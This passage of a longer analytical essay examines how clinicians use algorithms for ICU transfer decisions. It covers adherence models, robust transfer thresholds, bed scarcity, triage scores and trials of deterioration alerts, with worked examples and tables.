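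Clinicians also reject systems already in daily use. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis module, a different product from its Deterioration Index. The clinicians considered it useless, or even a competitor, because it gave a conclusion about whether the patient had sepsis when they needed help gathering evidence. The researchers built a prototype that suggests which laboratory test would most reduce the uncertainty, and clinicians liked it. But a study of six people recruited through personal contacts cannot show that the prototype would improve care.

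Over-reliance may be more common among beginners. Sivaraman and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed advice regardless of its quality, while novices relied too much on bad advice. The two juniors who gave in to the nurse fit that pattern. However, Festor and colleagues found that junior and senior doctors did not differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe advice.

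### Why experience may not correct a clinician's trust

Even after a year or two of using the algorithm, a doctor may not learn how far to trust it, because she never sees what would have happened if she had made the other decision.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows that even a perfectly rational decision-maker can fail to learn how good a machine is, and may go on overruling it some of the time indefinitely. In the model, as summarised in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022), she chooses whether to act, for example by taking a biopsy, and learns whether the machine was right only when she acts. If the machine recommends a biopsy and she declines, she gets no result to compare with its advice.

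The missing evidence on ICU transfers is mostly about how transferred patients would have done on the ward. Suppose an algorithm advises that 100 patients can stay on the ward. The doctor agrees about 60 and sends the other 40 to the ICU, although 38 of those would have recovered on the ward. Nearly all 40 do well in the ICU, so she cannot tell that the algorithm was right about 38 of them. Her only direct evidence about its advice to stay comes from the 60 patients she kept on the ward, and she will certainly hear about it if two of them collapse.

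A doctor gets better feedback when she overrules advice to transfer a patient than when she overrules advice to wait, because she can see whether a patient kept on the ward gets worse. She might therefore learn to trust the algorithm's warnings but not its advice to wait. A hospital could help by comparing patients whom one doctor moved against advice with similar patients whom another doctor left on the ward. It would need to record each recommendation and override as well as the outcome.

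Evidence from business suggests that experienced people can reduce profits when they override an algorithm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations and profitability fell by 5.8%. But the overrides helped with newer products whose sales were growing, for which the tool had little past data. On a ward, that would favour letting clinicians overrule the algorithm for patients unlike those in its records.

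### The adherence model

So far the advice has been fixed, and only the clinician's response has varied. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask what an algorithm should recommend when its designers know that people will follow only some of the recommendations. They define a policy as a rule that gives an action for every condition the patient may be in, and they mix two policies:

carried-out policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice.

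The adherence level, θ, is the share of recommendations that clinicians carry out, from 0 (they decide as they did before) to 1 (they follow every recommendation). One way to read the formula is that at each step the clinician follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise does what she usually would.

A hypothetical patient illustrates the effect. If she moves to the ICU now, she has a 94% chance of survival. If she waits, she has a 20% chance of getting worse, in which case her chance of survival is 80% with a prompt transfer and 50% without one. If she waits and does not get worse, she is certain to survive. The usual practice on her ward is not to transfer her, now or later.

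If staff carried out every recommendation, the best plan would be to wait and transfer her promptly if she got worse:

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.96.

An algorithm with final authority should therefore choose to wait. When it can only advise, the first half of the plan still happens, because clinicians wait anyway. The prompt transfer happens only a share θ of the time, so her chance of survival is

0.80 + 0.20 × [0.80θ + 0.50(1 − θ)] = 0.90 + 0.06θ.

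This is higher than 0.94 only if θ is above two thirds. So on a ward where clinicians follow half of the recommendations, the algorithm should recommend moving her now, even though that is not the best plan for her.

Clinicians can override that recommendation too. Suppose that when they do, she waits, and the algorithm recommends transfer again if she worsens. The advice to transfer now then gives

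0.94θ + (1 − θ) × (0.90 + 0.06θ),

and the two kinds of advice are still equally good at exactly two thirds.

| Adherence level | Survival if the advice is to wait, then transfer if worse | Survival if the advice is to transfer now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| 80% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| 67% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 91.2% | 91.8% |

A policy that works well when an algorithm carries it out can be bad advice for clinicians who are free to overrule it. The plan to wait fails as advice because its value depends on a later step that clinicians often skip. If clinicians follow the advice half the time, giving them the wrong advice leads to five more deaths in every 1,000 such patients.

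Developers often use past records to estimate how patients would fare if clinicians followed an algorithm's recommendations, without testing what happens when clinicians can overrule it. Sivaraman and colleagues cite one such estimate, that a sepsis model could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

### When the two together do worse than either

In the example above, advice never lowers survival below the 90% seen in usual practice. It could if two assumptions were changed. The first change is that clinicians normally transfer such patients at once, so 94% survive without any algorithm. The second is that clinicians never move a patient once they have left her on the ward, and every patient who worsens there without a transfer dies.

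The algorithm alone would still achieve 96% survival by waiting and transferring promptly. But if a doctor follows the advice to wait, the patient's chance of survival is now 0.80 + 0.16θ, which is below the 0.94 that clinicians achieve alone unless θ is above 0.875. If clinicians override more than one recommendation in eight, the clinicians and the algorithm together do worse than either would alone. This is because the advice puts patients in a situation that usual practice would have avoided, and clinicians handle that situation badly when they fall back on usual practice.

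Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example in which even rarer overrides can make having an algorithm worse than not having one. The recommended course starts slightly better than the usual one, but it passes through a stage where clinicians following their usual practice make a terrible choice. They suggest this could happen with a new treatment that the doctor is not used to prescribing. With the values they use for their graph, results are worse than with no algorithm when clinicians override more than one recommendation in 20.

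They also prove that, for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, advice designed for perfect adherence can do worse than usual practice by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the decision problem. The proof does not show how often real hospitals face problems where this happens.

Their simulation of a simplified treatment decision showed less harm. The patient has five possible levels of illness, and the doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug. Advice designed as if doctors would always follow it lost up to 6.5% of the achievable score when usual practice was always to give the low dose. The loss was at most 1.0% when usual practice was the medium dose and close to zero when it was the high dose. The harm from overrides thus depends heavily on what clinicians do instead.

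In the model, an algorithm that gives the best advice for a given adherence level, θ, never does worse than usual practice, and results never get worse as adherence rises. If the hospital knows only a range for θ, designing the algorithm for the lowest plausible value gives the best guaranteed result.

If each decision is independent and final, the best advice is the same whether or not clinicians can overrule the algorithm. The result is then a weighted average of the results of the algorithm's decision and the clinician's, so it cannot be worse than both. Transfer decisions rarely meet these conditions, because a patient who stays on the ward may need another decision within hours, and each patient who moves leaves one fewer bed for the next.

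The model assumes that a doctor who overrides the algorithm is returning to usual practice. This underrates doctors who override because they know something the algorithm doesn't, such as that a patient has refused a ventilator. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat overrides as random because the algorithm cannot observe the reasons for them, and they prove that the same advice is best even if clinicians deviate at the worst possible moments. The model is therefore useful for guarding against bad overrides, but it is a poor forecast for a ward where clinicians override for good reasons.

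### What the adherence level might be

A hospital cannot measure θ by counting how often clinicians and the algorithm agree, because some of them would have made the same choice anyway. The figures from Sivaraman and colleagues allow a rough correction. If participants agree with the model 33% of the time without seeing its advice, then with the advice they should agree

θ + (1 − θ) × 0.33

of the time. Setting this equal to 0.42 gives a θ of about 0.13, far below the two thirds needed in the example. The estimate rests on only 24 decisions without advice and 72 with it, about patients chosen because the model was likely to be controversial, so the true figure could be much higher or close to zero.

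Doctors in the London simulation would have let 71% of the safe recommendations run. They seem far more compliant, but the two studies differed in both the advice given and the question asked. Sivaraman and colleagues asked clinicians which treatment they would choose, while Festor and colleagues asked doctors whether they would block a treatment that was about to happen. A doctor may allow a reasonable plan that she would not have chosen herself.

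A hospital might therefore raise adherence considerably by making transfer the default and requiring a clinician to cancel it, but clinicians would probably also follow more of the bad recommendations. The London doctors would have allowed 17% of the unsafe doses, even though conditions were calm and the errors were meant to be obvious.

Adherence also probably varies between patients. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that practitioners may disregard an algorithm more often when a patient is critically ill. Clinicians who followed 90% of recommendations for stable patients but only 30% for deteriorating ones could have high average adherence and still skip the late transfers that a plan to wait depends on.

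### Aiming advice at clinicians' mistakes

One reason to change an algorithm's advice is that clinicians are expected to override some of it. Another is that some recommendations are wasted on clinicians who would have made the right decision anyway. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) propose designing recommendations around the human decisions that the advice would change. Their algorithm can recommend an action, recommend against it, or make no recommendation.

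For each patient, what matters is the decision the clinician would make without a recommendation and whether she would comply with one. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never pushes her in the opposite direction. Applied to transfers, the result is

value with advice = value of the clinician's own decisions + benefit of the transfers the advice adds − benefit of the transfers the advice prevents.

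A recommendation to transfer helps only if it leads the clinician to move a patient who would otherwise have stayed on the ward, and the patient benefits from the move. A recommendation against transfer helps only if it prevents a move that would have done more harm than good. Otherwise, the clinician already agrees with the recommendation, ignores it, or makes a worse decision by following it.

Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients with chronic lung disease and 100 recovering from surgery. On her own, she would decide correctly for 90 of the lung patients and 70 of the surgical patients, or 160 in total. The algorithm would be right for 80 and 85, so if she followed its advice on every patient, she would make 165 correct decisions. If she received and followed advice only on the surgical patients, she would make 175, because she is more accurate than the algorithm on the lung patients.

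McLaughlin and Spiess tested the approach in an online experiment in which people made 25 hiring decisions each, with different recommendation algorithms for different participants. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. They outperformed both people without advice and the best algorithm alone, a result known as complementarity. This is encouraging evidence for the method, but hiring imaginary applicants is very different from making decisions in intensive care. The researchers also knew every applicant's true ability, while a hospital has no such knowledge of its patients and would struggle even to find out where its clinicians go wrong.

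The method also works best if clinicians are more willing to take advice where their own judgement is poor. There is only partial evidence from the ICU that they are. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, three participants deferred to the model when they felt uncertain, but the seven who ignored it were often confident from the start. If a doctor is most confident about patients she systematically misjudges, she is most likely to reject the advice aimed at those mistakes.

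Another assumption is that a recommendation affects the patient only through the decision it was meant to inform. On a ward, a doctor might reject advice to transfer a patient but ask the nurse to check on them every hour. The advice would then have helped even though the hospital's records showed an override.

### Is it manipulation?

In the example where θ is one half, the algorithm recommends an immediate transfer because its designers expect clinicians to miss the later one. A doctor who reads "transfer now" will probably assume that moving this patient now is the best plan. She has final authority, but the designers chose what to tell her because they expected her not to do her job properly.

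Doctors make the same kind of adjustment for patients. A doctor may prescribe a once-a-day tablet because she expects the patient to miss doses of a slightly better drug taken three times a day. She is often right. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%. Few people would call this manipulative, and the doctor could explain her reasoning to the patient without embarrassment.

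That suggests hospitals could test whether the advice would still work if the clinician knew how its designers had arrived at it. A screen could state that patients like this one have a 94% chance of survival if they move now and 93% if they wait, given how often this ward carries out late transfers. It could add that waiting would give them a 96% chance if a prompt transfer were certain. A doctor who is on duty all night and intends to check the patient every hour would then have a good reason to disagree with the advice, because in her case waiting is better.

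If the reasoning is hidden, the same recommendation misleads that doctor. She follows it, and her patient's chance of survival falls from 96% to 94% because other clinicians don't reliably follow recommendations. Designing the algorithm for the lowest plausible level of adherence would make this happen more often. Inflating the displayed risk to frighten clinicians into compliance would be even worse, because it would give them a false number to use in every later decision about the patient.

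Designers should be equally open about withholding a recommendation. A doctor who sees no alarm may conclude that the patient is safe, when the designers only meant to leave the decision to her because doctors usually judge such patients better than the algorithm does. The screen should therefore distinguish "no recommendation" from "low risk".

A hospital can defensibly adjust the algorithm's advice to allow for expected overrides if it tells clinicians that it does so and shows them what the algorithm would recommend if they carried out the whole plan. Hiding the adjustment is manipulation, even when it saves lives on average, because it depends on doctors believing something false about the advice. Clinicians who know about the adjustment may discount the advice further. Openness could also raise adherence, because staff who see how many patients die because of missed transfers have a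 reason to stop missing them.

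## How scarce beds change the decision

A patient who takes the last ICU bed this afternoon may leave none for someone who collapses tonight. Suppose a unit has one free bed, and moving a man with pneumonia into it would raise his chance of survival by 8 percentage points. There is a 40% chance that, before another bed comes free, a second patient will arrive who would gain 30 points. The expected loss to later patients from using the bed now is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points, which is more than the man would gain. With three beds free, the chance of running out might be only 5%. The expected loss would then be 1.5 points, so he should move, even though his illness is the same.

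Bed scarcity is probably the best structural reason to give an algorithm more authority. A doctor is responsible for the patient already in their care, and will find it hard to hold back a bed for one who has not arrived. An algorithm could use data from the whole hospital to estimate how filling a bed would affect other patients, and apply that estimate to everyone equally. But it would need forecasts of arrivals, lengths of stay and benefit, and early warning scores such as eCART provide none of these. *Data-Driven Hospital Admission Control*, by Zhalechian, Keyvanshokooh and colleagues, comes closer. It describes an algorithm that uses both patient data and current occupancy to choose each patient's unit, with the aim of minimising readmissions.

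### A threshold for early transfers

Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*, asked when a hospital should move a ward patient to the ICU before she gets worse. Their model follows one patient in six-hour steps. At each step she is in one of ten severity groups, from 1 (least ill) to 10, based on a score that Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organisation, uses to predict deterioration within 12 hours. The hospital can move her to the ICU, which ends the model's run. If she stays on the ward, by the next step she may be in any severity group, or she may have recovered and gone home, died, or "crashed", meaning she needs an emergency transfer.

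The researchers gave each ending a relative value.

| How the ward stay ends | Patient survives | Patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ICU | 250 | 30 |
| Early transfer to the ICU | 190 | 10 |
| Crash, then the ICU | 160 | 20 |

The model assigns 250 to a patient who survives without using the ICU and 190 to one who survives after using it, because the second patient occupied a bed. The difference is in effect a penalty for using a bed, and it is the only way scarcity enters the model.

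In the Kaiser data, 47.61% of patients died after a crash and 0.09% after an early transfer, so a crash is worth about 93 on average and an early transfer about 190. Ignoring delays and deaths on the ward, the hospital should move a patient whose chance of eventually crashing is p if

250 × (1 − p) + 93 × p < 190,

which means if p is above about 38%. If beds became scarcer and the value of an early transfer fell to 160, with the other values unchanged, she should move only if p were above about 57%.

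The full model compares the value of an early transfer with the value of waiting, which is the sum of

- the chance of being in each severity group at the next step × the value of being there
- the chance of a crash × its value
- the chance of recovery × its value
- the chance of death × its value.

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy is to transfer everyone above some level of severity. An early transfer is worth the same for every group, while waiting is worth less as severity rises, so if transfer is better than waiting for group 6, it is also better for groups 7 to 10. The proof starts with a threshold rule and repeatedly improves it. Each improved rule is also a threshold rule, and this procedure is known to converge on the best policy.

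The two most important conditions are that the combined value of the last three items does not rise with severity, and that the chance of still being on the ward at the next step falls quickly enough as severity rises. With the values in the table, the second condition requires that chance to fall by about 24% with each step up in severity, which would leave the sickest group with less than a tenth of the healthiest group's chance. The researchers report that their data meet this condition, though such a steep fall over six hours is surprising. If the condition failed, a threshold might still be best, but the proof would not guarantee it.

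The model also gives every early transfer the same value, although high-risk patients do not always benefit greatly from transfer. The researchers say the proof extends to values that vary with severity, but values based on a single severity score would still be the same for two equally ill patients, even if ICU treatment could save only one of them.

### Allowing for errors in the estimates

The chances of moving between groups are estimates from past patients. To allow for errors, Grand-Clément and colleagues looked for the policy with the best worst case:

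maximise, over policies, the lowest expected value under any plausible set of chances.

If each chance can be wrong independently, the worst case is extreme because it makes recovery less likely and death more likely in every group at once. The researchers therefore preferred a version that builds all ten groups' chances from eight shared patterns. This links errors in different groups, as would happen if a common factor, such as genetics, affected how patients' illnesses progress.

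The robust policy provably never has a higher threshold than the ordinary one, so it transfers at least as many patients. With the Kaiser data, the ordinary policy transferred patients in group 6 and above, and the robust policy also transferred group 5.

This result follows partly from which estimates the model treats as uncertain. The patient's prospects on the ward can be worse than estimated, but the value of an early transfer is fixed, so assuming worse outcomes always favours the ICU. Uncertainty about the effect of ICU care could favour waiting, and it is large. Grieve and colleagues' estimate of that effect in British hospitals ranged from a large reduction in deaths to a substantial increase.

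The 0.09% death rate after early transfer is especially suspect. In *An Examination of Early Transfers to the ICU*, Hu, Chan and colleagues studied the same Kaiser hospitals and found that 2.2% of patients who never went to the ICU died. If patients whom doctors moved early died far less often than that, they were probably an unusual group, and their death rate is weak evidence of what would happen if an algorithm moved many more people.

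### What the Kaiser simulations found

Grand-Clément and colleagues used data from 174,632 stays at 21 Kaiser hospitals to simulate a whole hospital with a limited number of ICU beds. Early transfers happened only when a bed was free. If a patient crashed while the ICU was full, the patient there who was closest to leaving went back to the ward to make room.

In the simulated hospital, transferring more patients to the ICU early reduced mortality and length of stay but raised ICU occupancy. Transferring the top five severity groups, about 10% of patients, reduced mortality and length of stay without significantly raising occupancy or the share of patients sent out of the ICU early. The results were similar when patients waited for a bed instead of displacing someone. More patients had to wait, but the average wait was shorter because those transferred early spent less time in the ICU.

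The results were much less stable when the researchers looked for the most damaging errors in the estimates than when they changed the estimates at random.

| Errors in the estimated chances | Relative change in mortality | Relative change in length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Random, within 95% confidence intervals | 3.8% on average, 8.8% at most | 0.3% to 1.0% on average |
| Worst case, smallest linked errors | Rise of 18% to 23% | Rise of up to 2.5% |
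| Worst case, other sets of errors | Rise of 40% to 50% | Rise of up to 5.0% |

The smallest linked errors changed individual probabilities by only about 1 in 10,000, though a few resulting values fell slightly outside the confidence intervals. Small errors matter because the model applies them every six hours. An extra 1 in 2,000 chance of dying at each step adds about half a percentage point over two and a half days, a large increase when only about 3% of patients die. A hospital that tested an algorithm only against random errors could easily be too confident in it.

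Allowing for errors in the estimates can also lead to fewer transfers. The researchers imagine a manager who wants to keep average ICU occupancy at or below 72%. If she relies on the estimates, she transfers group 5 and above, or 27.1% of patients, but occupancy could reach 74.0% in the worst case. If she plans for the worst case, she transfers only group 6 and above, or 10.2% of patients, and occupancy reaches at most 71.9%. Uncertainty about how patients will fare on the ward is a reason to transfer more of them early, but uncertainty about bed supply is a reason to transfer fewer. Somebody has to decide how much each risk matters before an algorithm can choose a threshold.

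The simulation models something close to full automation, because it assumes that staff move a patient as soon as her score crosses the threshold, if a bed is free. In practice, as the researchers acknowledge, an alert may lead to more tests, or staff may find that the alert was an error or that the patient has refused rescue treatment. The simulation compares this rule with never moving anyone early, so it does not test whether the rule would do better than doctors who choose which patients to move early.

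Hu and colleagues had earlier concluded from their own simulations that moving only the sickest patients early could reduce deaths without adding to congestion, but that moving too many could make care worse. Grand-Clément and colleagues report that thresholds that varied with the number of free beds did about as well in those simulations as fixed ones. This weakens the structural argument for an algorithm, because if a fixed threshold works nearly as well, a hospital could print it on a chart and leave the exceptions to its doctors.

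### How clinicians ration beds

Doctors already consider bed availability, but they have no agreed method for doing so. Oerlemans, Wollersheim and colleagues (2016) note in *Rationing in the intensive care unit in case of full bed occupancy* that there is no international consensus on how to handle requests when a unit is full. None of the ten ICUs in *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* had a standard triage protocol. *Decision Model for Allocation of Intensive Care Unit Beds* cites a survey in Milan in which 67% of ICU doctors said they often received requests when no bed was free, and 86% acknowledged that some admissions were inappropriate, for reasons including clinical doubt, lack of time and pressure from superiors.

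In *ICU Admission Control* (2015), Kim, Chan and colleagues measured the effect of a busy ICU on 70,133 patients admitted through the emergency departments of 15 American hospitals. They counted an ICU as busy when its occupancy exceeded its own 95th percentile. On average, patients were 53% less likely to enter the ICU when it was busy, and admission rates fell at every level of severity.

Admissions also depended on how many patients had recently left the ICU, how many emergency patients had recently entered it, and how ill the last of those emergency patients had been, though none of these factors was correlated with how ill the next patient was. Hospital staff suggested explanations to the researchers: an intensivist may want to show continuing demand for a nurse whose patient has just left, and an emergency doctor who has just won several beds may have less bargaining power for the next.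 An algorithm could ignore these factors.

Bed shortages explain only part of how doctors decide whom to admit. According to *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage*, ICUs in earlier studies refused between 24% and 57% of patients, but in most studies few of the refusals were because the unit was full. Doctors may also refuse patients they consider too well or too sick to benefit.

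Kim and colleagues simulated a year in a 21-bed ICU to see whether a rule could do better. They first modelled the doctors' existing decisions, then added one bed, and finally replaced the decisions with rules that require a larger expected benefit as the unit fills. One kind of rule used only recorded data, such as age, diagnosis and laboratory results. The other also used doctors' observations missing from those data, such as a patient's mental state.

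| Outcome per year | Existing decisions | One more bed | Rule using recorded data | Rule also using doctors' observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmissions | 2,550 | 4 fewer | 27 fewer | 35 fewer |
| Later moves from ward to ICU | 763 | 6 fewer | 15 more | 39 fewer |
| Years of hospital bed use, including readmissions | 273 | 0.4 fewer | 2.2 fewer | 9.2 fewer |
| Estimated saving | | $0.4 million | $1.9 million | $8.1 million |

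The researchers designed a separate rule for each outcome, so no single rule would achieve all the results in a column. Even so, better use of the existing beds saved more than adding a bed, which would cost about $0.8 million a year.

The table supports both sides of the argument over who should decide. A rule with less information than the doctors beat them on readmissions and bed use, which suggests that they weighed what they knew poorly or misjudged when to hold beds back. But the rule did worse on later moves to the ICU, and adding the doctors' observations more than quadrupled the saving. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the best arrangement is for doctors to report what they see and an algorithm to allocate the beds.

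The $8.1 million figure is too optimistic because it assumes that a rule could make perfect use of what the doctors saw, which the hospitals never recorded. The researchers inferred the value of that information from a statistical link between admissions and outcomes that the recorded data could not explain.

The rules also leave out deaths, because the researchers found no significant effect of ICU admission on mortality. They suggest that doctors find a bed for patients at high risk of death whom the ICU could help, however busy it is. A comparison between busy and quiet times would miss the effect of admission on those patients. If so, doctors ration beds where doing so causes the fewest deaths, and an algorithm would have to match them on this before it saved any money.

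Some rationing errors might be fixed without changing who decides. In the experiments in *Admission Control Biases in Hospital Unit Capacity Management* (Kim, Tong and Peden, 2019), physicians and paid online participants managed a simulated hospital unit. Small obstacles, such as having to type a password to see how many beds were occupied, led physicians to make most admission decisions without checking. When admissions were more noticeable than discharges, physicians underestimated the number of free beds and kept the unit emptier than they otherwise would have. A screen that always shows the number of free beds might prevent these errors.

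The experiments also showed that random mistakes can leave a unit too full or too empty, depending on whether doctors have more chances to admit wrongly or to refuse wrongly. An algorithm that applied the same rule every time would avoid these random mistakes, but if the rule were wrong, the algorithm would still apply it to every patient.

### Discharge as a source of beds

A hospital can also free a bed by discharging someone from the ICU. Chan, Farias and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing Intensive Care Unit Discharge Decisions with Patient Readmissions*, study full units that may have to discharge a current patient when a new one arrives. The literature reviewed in *Managing admission and discharge processes in intensive care units* links both delayed admission and early discharge under bed pressure to worse outcomes. An algorithm that decided only on transfers into the ICU would therefore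 be making only part of a joint decision about admission and discharge.

In *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* (2025), Wu, Shirley and colleagues built a model to estimate each hour whether a patient was ready to leave. They trained it on data from 17,852 ICU admissions between 2015 and 2019 to predict discharge without death or ICU readmission in the following 72 hours. In a separate group of 509 patients from 2020, its AUC was 0.85. Physicians agreed with the model on 84.5% of patients. Patients whom physicians discharged when the model classified them as not ready had 2.32 times the risk of death or readmission within 72 hours (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.9).

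The study is good evidence that the model can identify risky discharges, and a hospital could reasonably ask for a second look when the model flags one. It does not show that the model should make the decision. The study was retrospective, so no patient stayed in the ICU because of a flag. Some of the flagged patients may have been frail and at high risk anywhere, and keeping them longer might not have helped. The interval also includes a risk only slightly higher than the comparison group's.

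A riskier discharge can be the right choice when another patient needs the bed more. Suppose sending a man to the ward today raises his risk of dying from 2% to 4%, and his bed goes to a woman whose chance of survival rises by 15 percentage points. The physician would be right to discharge him, even though the model would correctly identify the discharge as risky. To judge the physicians fairly, researchers would also need to know who was waiting for each bed and what happened to them.

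The model also classified patients as ready for discharge a median of 5 to 9 hours before they left, depending on the threshold. The average ICU stay in the simulation by Kim, Chan and colleagues was 60 hours. If every stay were five hours shorter, a 21-bed unit could treat as many patients as one with nearly 23 beds. But nobody tested whether patients would have been safe leaving earlier, and some may have been waiting for a ward bed or transport. The model was also trained on physicians' discharge decisions, so its performance might change if it made those decisions itself.

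### Pandemic triage by organ failure

Some triage protocols in the COVID-19 pandemic would have used organ-failure scores to ration intensive care. The best-known score, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. These protocols generally gave patients with high scores lower priority because they were less likely to survive even with treatment. An early warning system instead alerts staff to the sickest patients first. A hospital that gave an algorithm final authority would have to specify when severe illness is a reason to refuse a patient rather than admit them.

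A fixed score spares an exhausted doctor from choosing which of two patients gets a bed, and it leaves a record that others can check. But patients with the same score may not have the same chance of survival. Suppose that among patients with a score of 10 who receive intensive care, 30% die in one group and 20% in another. A rule that refuses everyone with a score of 10 would turn away patients in the second group even though they have a better chance of survival than their score implies.

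Critics of the protocols argued that SOFA could put Black patients at a disadvantage. The score counts creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and long-term kidney disease is more common among Black Americans. A patient whose creatinine has been high for years could receive the same points as one whose kidneys failed this week, and so lose priority for a condition that may pose much less immediate danger.

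Defenders of rule-based triage argue that without a score, doctors would still have to ration, and their judgement could be just as biased but harder to audit. A hospital can test a score for errors in each group and then adjust the points or the cut-off. This is a good argument for a written rule, but only if someone checks how the rule treats different patients and has the power to change it. Letting a doctor make exceptions for long-standing kidney disease could correct some errors immediately, but it would also bring back some of the discretion the rule was meant to limit.

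## What happened in hospitals that let algorithms raise the alarm

Hospitals have so far used algorithms to watch patients' records and raise an alarm when the risk of deterioration gets too high, but not to ration beds. Several hospitals have measured whether patients did better as a result, and the results ranged from no detectable effect to a large fall in deaths. They probably differ partly because of who received the alarm and partly because of how well the researchers could compare patients with and without it.

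### A page to the charge nurse

*A trial of a real‐time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013) describes a randomised experiment at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. The algorithm used 36 kinds of data, including breathing rate and blood pressure, to estimate each patient's chance of an ICU transfer, updating the estimate whenever new data arrived. The researchers paired eight medical wards by how often the algorithm would have raised alerts in the past, and randomly chose one ward from each pair to receive alerts for most of 2011.

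On those four wards, the software paged the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift. The nurse was supposed to assess the patient and inform the responsible doctor, or call the rapid response team if the patient was much worse. On the other four wards, the software recorded the alerts but didn't send them to anyone, so the researchers could compare patients who had crossed the same threshold.

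| Patients with an alert | Alert sent to the charge nurse | Alert recorded only |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,194 | 1,159 |
| Moved to the ICU | 192 (16%) | 166 (14%) |
| Died in hospital | 127 (11%) | 117 (10%) |
| Median stay | 7.1 days | 6.9 days |

None of these differences was significant. The algorithm had identified patients at higher risk, since 10.4% of those with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others. The alerts also left time to act, coming a median of 25.5 hours before transfer among patients who went to the ICU.

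The researchers suspected that asking a nurse to telephone a doctor was too weak a response. They did not check whether the nurses made the calls, or whether the doctors changed anything as a result. The trial therefore doesn't show whether staff ignored the alarms or acted on them without benefit. For their next trial, the researchers planned to notify the rapid response team directly.

The trial was also too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. If patients are treated as independent, its results are compatible with anything from about two fewer deaths per 100 alerted patients to three more. The true range is wider because the trial randomised whole wards. Kaiser Permanente later reported 16% fewer deaths with its own alarm. The same relative reduction in St. Louis would have prevented fewer than two deaths per 100 patients, which the trial could easily have missed.

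### Alarms with a response team behind them

In Kaiser's system, the Advance Alert Monitor, a nurse working remotely reviews the records of patients whom the algorithm has identified as high-risk and passes the results to the rapid response team at the patient's hospital. Kaiser introduced the system in stages at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. The comparison group was patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals that did not yet have the system.

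*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that patients were less likely to die within 30 days of an alert in hospitals where the alert system was running (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The study covers 15,487 stays with the system and 28,462 without.

A staggered start is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a bad winter for influenza affects hospitals with and without the system. But the stays without the system were still earlier on average, so some of the difference could come from a general improvement in care. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, count the Kaiser study among those whose methods leave them open to bias.

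A smaller British study gives a better idea of what a team does once the alarm reaches it. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a district general hospital before and after the hospital installed a system that sent abnormal vital signs straight to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs that open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%).

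The number of patients with a "do not attempt resuscitation" order also rose, from 99 to 135. So a visit from the team may lead to more treatment on the ward or to an agreement to limit treatment. An algorithm that could only order or withhold a transfer would not have done either. The study had no comparison wards, so other changes at the hospital could explain the fall in deaths.

Comparison wards would have helped. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, describes how Canadian researchers evaluated CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert for general medicine patients. They compared admissions from before and after the alerts began, using 13,649 from general medicine and 8,470 from other medical units that never had the alerts. With this method, called difference-in-differences, if the death rate fell by 0.5 percentage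 points on the wards with alerts and by 0.2 points on the others, the estimated effect of the alerts would be a reduction of only 0.3 points.

According to the same review, nurses used CHARTwatch's risk information to decide whom to monitor and how to assign patients. A charge nurse might give the sickest patient to a colleague with fewer other patients, which could save a life even if no one considered an ICU transfer.

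Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* covers 2,740 patients on four units in New York, where the hospital sent some alerts and suppressed others. As in St. Louis, the patients whose alerts were suppressed serve as a comparison group. But Mount Sinai did not randomise, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their survival.

Alarms can help patients even when they do not summon a team. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which an algorithm analysed heart tracings and warned the physician when a patient had a high risk of death. Significantly fewer patients died within 90 days when physicians received the warnings. A physician can order treatment herself, whereas the charge nurse in St. Louis had to persuade someone else to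 do it. That difference may matter more than whether the recipient belongs to a response team, although the two trials used very different tests.

### Either side of a score of 65

Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, which also triggered the alarms at RWJBarnabas, but responded to it differently. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the physician. The alert prompted them to meet and go through a checklist of possible reasons for the deterioration. They were expected to consider preventive steps, but the hospital required no particular action.

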